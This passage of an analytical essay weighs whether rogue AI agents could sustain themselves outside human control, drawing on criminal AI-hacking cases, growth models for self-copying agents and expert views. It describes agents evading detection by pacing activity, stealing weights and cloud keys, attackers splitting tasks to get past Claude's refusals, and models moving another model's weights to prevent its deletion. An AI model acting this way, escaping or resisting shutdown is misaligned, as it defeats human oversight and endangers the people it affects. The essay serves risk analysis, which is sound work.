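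Air and colleagues similarly write that such a population would have "no single off switch". According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, no single party would have the authority, either, to enforce a shutdown across all the organisations whose systems the agents were using. The framework's suggested limits, such as caps on spending and on the number of agents, therefore have to be in place before anything goes wrong. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers extreme responses, including electromagnetic pulses and an attempt to shut down the global internet, and thinks even these might not be enough.

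One objection is that a large population is easier to find, because more agents commit more crimes, rent more machines and leave more traces. METR's scenario requires the groups to be independent, but copies of one model would probably behave in similar ways. In every campaign Unit 42 studied, its investigators could recognise agents by how the agents laid out their commands, so defenders who had caught one group might know what to look for in the others.

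Another objection is that even if nobody can stop agents from stealing money, governments could make it hard to spend on GPUs by requiring sellers and rental companies to check their customers properly. This would probably keep a rogue population small compared with legitimate AI companies, but it probably wouldn't eliminate it. There are already many GPUs outside the large data centres, and an agent that could pay human intermediaries wouldn't have to buy them in its own name.

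METR's argument seems fairly convincing about the last few copies of a rogue agent, which could be very hard to find. It is weaker about large numbers of copies, because an agent trying to multiply has to keep taking risks that a hidden one can avoid. No agent in the criminal cases has tested either part of the argument.

### When a population grows

Whether a rogue population grows depends on how quickly copies multiply and how long each one lasts. If an average copy makes more than one new copy before somebody shuts it down, numbers grow. Otherwise they fall. The condition for growth is:

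new copies per day × average survival in days > 1

The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity for AI agents outside a laboratory. Each copy makes 0.05 new copies a day, or one every 20 days. The last column starts with 100 copies and assumes the rates stay constant.

| New copies per day | Average survival | New copies per lifetime | Copies after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
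| 0.05 | 10 days | 0.5 | About 5 |
| 0.05 | 20 days | 1.0 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 30 days | 1.5 | About 270 |

The agents are equally capable in every row, and only the time people take to shut them down differs. The ShinyHunters affiliate's stolen AI key worked for about three weeks, just over the break-even point in this example. The closeness of the two figures is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, but the example shows that delays as long as those investigators have seen could matter.

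Faster copying leaves defenders much less time to remove copies. The Toronto worm went from one agent to about 20 copies in a week on a network with no defenders, an average of about 0.43 new copies per copy per day. At that rate, defenders would have to remove each copy within an average of 2.3 days to stop the growth. The real internet is much harder for a worm to spread through, so this rate is better treated as an extreme case.

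Crawley and Tanaka use the same basic condition for agents that work independently, then ask what happens if agents get better at breaking in when they work together. In one of their examples, a joint attempt by 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, but the population needs a 20% success rate to replace its losses. Each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4%. The population shrinks if it starts with 16 agents and grows if it starts with more than about 463, even though the individual agents are no more capable. A laboratory that tested only the smaller group would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't sustain itself.

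Crawley and Tanaka present this as a simple model, not a forecast. The result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful joint attempt adds new agents in proportion to the existing population, so 1,000 agents gain ten times as many as 100 do. That makes sense if the attempt gives access to a practically unlimited supply of machines. But suppose each success opens one server with room for four more copies, and a tenth of the population disappears between attempts. The population would then shrink whenever it exceeded 40, even if every attempt succeeded. The model also assumes that larger populations are no easier to detect, though Crawley and Tanaka say it could account for a higher risk of detection.

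Their more practical point is that developers have little data on large groups of agents. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of no more than 16.

Chance also matters when there are few copies. In the illustrative case that produces growth, where each copy makes 0.05 new copies a day and survives 30 days on average, a single copy and all its descendants would still die out about two times in three, because the first copy often disappears before it spreads. If ten copies started independently, all of them and their descendants would die out less than 2% of the time.

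This makes an incomplete takedown risky. If defenders removed 90 of 100 copies and the rates stayed the same, the population would recover about 98% of the time. Even if they removed 98, it would recover slightly more than half the time. To do better, they would have to find almost every copy or keep the survivors from lasting 20 days.

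## What can be inferred from criminal cases about rogue AI

Any rogue population has to begin with an AI system that can keep itself running, and nobody has publicly documented one. People who think such a system is possible therefore have to reason largely from operations in which criminals were still involved. Their argument has three premises:

- AI agents have carried out every step of persistence in real operations.
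- A rogue AI would need to carry out the same steps.
- An agent that can do the steps separately, with some human help, could do them together without any.

If all of these are true, autonomous persistence is already feasible. None of them is quite true as it stands.

### Whether the steps add up

In criminal cases, agents have stolen credentials, moved through networks and rebuilt malware after it was detected, but they haven't been shown to carry out every step a rogue AI would need to persist on its own. People handled most of the money, and it's unclear whether agents or people set up the models that ran in hijacked cloud environments. No public account describes an agent that lost its own server and found another.

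The documented steps also come from different operations. GTG-50029 had a supply of stolen AI keys, and GTG-20006 had agents that rebuilt malware, but no agent is known to have had both. Both groups used Claude models, though, so one family of models could do both jobs. The groups differed mainly in the software and instructions they built around the model. An agent on its own would need to have all of that software or write it.

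A rogue AI would need only some of what criminals need. It would have no use for customer databases unless it could sell them, and it wouldn't have to run a website threatening to publish them. Its most important requirement would be to keep a model running, which most of these criminals did by paying for an account or stealing a key. The criminal cases therefore provide a lot of evidence about intrusion but much less about whether a rogue AI could meet that requirement.

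Anthropic reports that ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, which is about the size Barnett estimates for the weights of the top open models. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubt that large models could spread as criminals' other tools do, because moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would probably look suspicious. The ShinyHunters theft shows that a transfer that large can succeed, though Anthropic doesn't report whether the provider noticed it while it was happening.

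Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, makes a stronger objection in the same article. He says a model as powerful as Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources to run. A stolen model needs GPUs at its destination, not just the disk space that would be enough for stolen data.

The premise about combining the steps is the weakest, because a person who does very little may still be essential. Suppose an operation has one fault a week that would end it if nobody fixed it. An agent that can fix 80% of these faults by itself has an 11% chance of lasting ten weeks and a 0.3% chance of lasting six months. An agent that can fix 99% of them has a 77% chance of lasting six months.

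With an operator on call, both agents would probably get through the six months. The operator would step in about five times for the worse agent, a tiny share of the work. An investigator could accurately call that operation almost entirely autonomous, but without the operator it would almost certainly have failed.

The criminal cases remove one reason for doubting that autonomous persistence is feasible, though they don't prove that it is. Sceptics can no longer reasonably object, as they could before 2025, that agents would get lost in real networks, which are much messier than test environments.

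### Who publishes the cases

Most of the public evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sell AI, and Palo Alto Networks and Trend Micro sell protection against attacks. These companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have an incentive to pick dramatic ones because those make better reports.

A single genuine case, however unusual, is enough to show that an agent can take over a cloud environment. Showing that agents usually can would take more evidence, which matters because an agent trying to persist would have to succeed repeatedly.

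Not all the companies benefit from talk of rogue AI, either. A security company can sell protection against human criminals just as well as protection against AI. In a CNN story carried by CTV News, specialists from IBM, the security company CrowdStrike and the cyber insurer Resilience mostly play down the idea of rogue AI. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says that an ordinary user of ChatGPT or Claude isn't going to break into the FBI by accident.

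A more likely bias is towards exaggerating the agent's part in an attack, because that part is newsworthy and is the part investigators can see. An AI company has records of what an attacker asked its model to do, but not of the hours the attacker may have spent fixing a server, buying accounts or talking to a partner.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has also studied a much wider group of attackers than its case reports cover. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched 13,873 recorded actions to MITRE's catalogue of attackers' behaviour and counted how many accounts had used AI for each type of behaviour.

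| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening the victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used Claude to build their tools, and only 54 used it to move through a victim's network. Although about 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, few of those attackers can have let it carry out the later stages of an attack.

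Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers only some of the accounts the company banned in that period, chosen because they had enough detail for a thorough assessment. Busy accounts probably met that standard more often, so the average banned account may have been even less advanced than those studied.

The bans may have had the opposite effect on the figures. If Anthropic banned an attacker who was still writing malware, its records wouldn't include what the attacker did next, perhaps with another company's model. The 6.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how many attackers eventually used AI for lateral movement.

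The share of accounts the study rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. This is fairly weak evidence that attacks were becoming more autonomous, because the risk score adds together the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm. An account can therefore score highly for malware that nobody is known to have used.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. They also found that the most common techniques, and how often attackers used them, changed little over the year. Attackers shifted somewhat towards work inside victims' networks. Their use of AI to look for accounts there rose by 8.9%, while their use of it for phishing fell by 8.6%. But these changes are small compared with the increase in the risk ratings.

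Accounts that used AI for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues treat lateral movement as the best marker of a dangerous attacker. However, their scoring gives extra weight to techniques like lateral movement, which partly explains the difference.

The group GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, which was more than the median account's 16 but fewer than several low-risk accounts used. GTG-1002 stood out because its software let Claude connect the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. So in 2025, many attackers knew the techniques, but few had software like this.

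An AI system trying to persist would have to work more like GTG-1002 than like the median account, so we can learn little from the wider sample about the limits of what agents can do. Few attackers in the sample had tried to use agents as extensively as GTG-1002 did. As a result, there is very little data on how reliably agents work when used that way.

### What investigators miss

Investigators can study only detected operations. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), its commentary on the 832 accounts, that Anthropic sees misuse only of its own models. Sophisticated attackers may use open-weight models or other providers to avoid monitoring, so the firm concludes that the data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing.

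Criminals have also had little access to the strongest models. Anthropic's September report covers seven kinds of misuse, and Fable and Mythos models appear in only one case, which involved distillation (training one model on another's output).

Refusals also made the criminals' agents less effective. GTG-1002's operators broke their attacks into separate tasks partly so that Claude would not recognise them as attacks. An agent that sees only one piece of a plan can't improve the rest of it. A rogue AI would know its own plan, although any safety training would carry over to a copy of its weights and might lead it to refuse some steps.

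A rogue AI might also be more patient than a thief. In one ShinyHunters breach, the affiliates went from first access to bulk data theft within hours because they wanted to take as much as they could before anyone stopped them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, predicts that early attempts by AI systems to gain power will leave obvious traces. A more capable agent, however, might learn to pace its activity and make it look legitimate.

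An agent that didn't have to hurry could also save money by running for only part of each day. At the illustrative rental price used earlier, four GPUs cost $192 a day if the model runs all the time, but only $8 if it runs for one hour. Running for an hour a day would therefore cost about $240 a month, plus storage, and would attract less attention. However, the agent might not be running when somebody cancelled its account, and so would be unable to respond.

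These biases affect different abilities, so they don't cancel each other out. The cases probably understate how well AI systems can break in and hide, because of undetected operations, weaker models and refusals. Because humans helped, the cases overstate how long an agent could keep going alone, especially when it has to pay for something or recover from a serious failure.

### Reasons to persist

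Some researchers think motive matters more than any of these abilities. Air and colleagues, whose agents copied themselves when told to, write that current systems may not yet have "persistent motivations to self-replicate". Live Science cites a September 2025 study that similarly argues that an agent's objectives, autonomy and access to tools matter far more than whether it can start another copy of itself.

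The usual reply is that an agent could have reason to preserve itself even if it doesn't value its own survival. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that any sufficiently capable agent with a long-term objective may find it rational to protect its computing power, money, credentials and copies, because losing them would make the objective harder to achieve.

Ball himself notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident did not copy their weights or try to get replacement computing power, which seems to count against this argument. But their objective was short, so the incident doesn't show what an agent with a year-long assignment would do.

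Training could make an agent more or less likely to try to persist. Robert Wiblin argues that developers in effect reward agents for convincing people that they have solved a problem. If so, an agent has a reason to take whatever resources it needs until somebody accepts its answer, but not afterwards. However, Air and colleagues point out that AI companies are training models to work independently towards longer-term goals. The longer an assignment takes, the longer staying active helps an agent to complete it.

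There is also some evidence that models will act to keep other models running. *Signals in the Noise* cites a study by Potter and colleagues (2026) in which models moved another model's weights to a different server to prevent their deletion. This comes closer to showing a motive for persistence than anything in the criminal cases, though it's not clear how often models would do this outside a study.

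A person could also give an agent a motive and then leave it to run on its own. Ball writes that he has met people, some of them "quite well-resourced", who intend to release self-sustaining agents. Some see it as performance art, and others are convinced computation can never be unsafe. He doesn't name them, so readers can't check how serious they are.

An agent released in this way would not need to develop its own goal of surviving, because its creator would have written one for it. Criminal cases are therefore more relevant, since they show what agents can do when someone else provides the goal. It remains unclear whether an agent could keep running without its creator's money and repairs.

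### What the lack of a confirmed case proves

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of an AI system that had sustained itself outside human control. An agent can be rogue without sustaining itself, so claims that rogue AI has arrived, such as *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, March 2026), don't show that an AI system has sustained itself. Sourbut wrote in October that "the rogue AI agents are here", but still classed full escape as hypothetical.

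The lack of a confirmed case is evidence that no such system exists, but its strength depends on how likely people would be to hear about one. Suppose you start with a 20% probability that at least one exists. If there would be a 50% chance of public confirmation, hearing of none lowers the probability to about 11%:

(0.20 × 0.50) ÷ (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80) = 0.11

The numerator is the probability that a system exists and nobody has confirmed it. The denominator is that probability plus the 80% probability that no system exists. If an existing system would have a 90% chance of being publicly confirmed, the probability that one exists, given no confirmation, falls to about 2%.

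| Chance that the public would know | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 47% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 2% | 9% |

In the top row, hearing nothing makes almost no difference. The starting figures are only illustrative, and no criminal case gives a good way to choose between them.

A rogue AI is probably less likely to be publicly confirmed than to be detected, because somebody has to notice the activity, work out that no person is directing it, and then publish the finding. If the chances of these steps were 80%, 60% and 50%, the public would hear about only 24% of such systems. If no report appeared, a 20% starting probability that such a system exists would then fall only to 16%.

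The hardest part of identifying a rogue AI could be working out that it has no operator. Investigators never identified who was behind some of the attacks in 2026, such as the five in Switzerland. They reasonably assume that a person was responsible, because that has always been the case before. There is no sign that any of those attacks lacked an operator, but an attack by a rogue AI using stolen keys might look much the same.

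Incidents can also take months to become public. In May 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's began posting on a little-used German wiki, where they left about 18,000 posts, according to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on June 21, and the agents abruptly stopped posting the next day, which suggests that the company had found out. The public learned of the activity only on September 4, when outside researchers published their findings.

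That was more than three months after the first successful post and about 11 weeks after OpenAI apparently knew. Almost all of the messages had been on a public website, and the agents evidently weren't trying very hard to hide. The lack of a confirmed case in December is therefore weak evidence that no such system began running in the autumn.

The absence of publicly known cases is much better evidence against a large population of rogue systems than against a small one. If ten rogue systems existed and each had an independent 50% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about 0.1%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be about 35%. The systems might not be independent, because copies of one model could all hide in the same effective way, but a large population would still have more chances to make a mistake.

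### Where commentators disagree

Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, thinks it isn't obvious how many rogue AIs exist today. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* quotes him as writing, "I wouldn't be terribly surprised if the number was greater than zero already". He expects any that do exist to be bad at what they do and not to last long without substantial human help. He thinks there will be many in a few years.

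Achiam doesn't point to any particular system, so his view is an expert's guess. It fits the criminal cases, in which agents depended on people to keep them running. But an AI that needs substantial human help would not meet the definition of autonomous persistence.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who used to run the Allen Institute for AI, regards AI as just the tool. "It's the humans that we need to watch out for," he told CNN. Plenty of evidence supports this view of present harm. CTV News cites an IBM report that AI drove one in four data breaches between February 2025 and March 2026, but nobody has attributed any breach to a self-sustaining AI.

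It is weaker as a prediction. Every criminal case involves a criminal, so a sample of such cases can't show what agents would do without one. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI are better evidence on that point, and Etzioni himself calls the recent incidents a "canary in the coal mine".

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, gives a more fundamental reason for doubt. He says in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that OpenAI's agents did what their training had rewarded, including communicating with one another. If he is right, agents' behaviour depends on what developers reward, but developers could reward persistence without meaning to.

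Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, describes in the same article how an agent might escape. It could run on a cloud provider's machines, either by paying for them or by using an account without the owner's knowledge. Criminals have already used hijacked cloud accounts to run models, so the second route is plausible. Aguirre's claim that there would then be "no one to turn you off" goes too far, since the cloud provider still could.

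People disagree more about the consequences. Achiam doubts that rogue AIs will be anywhere near as catastrophic as many people predict, because he questions how much power they would have to coerce anyone. But according to the blog that quotes him, agents could get that power by taking over the software behind banks, electricity grids and air traffic control. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months.

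Taking over the internet would require far more than persistence. An agent that ran for an hour a day on $8 of rented computing power would prove Achiam right about the number of rogue AIs, but it would be very far from what Amodei fears.
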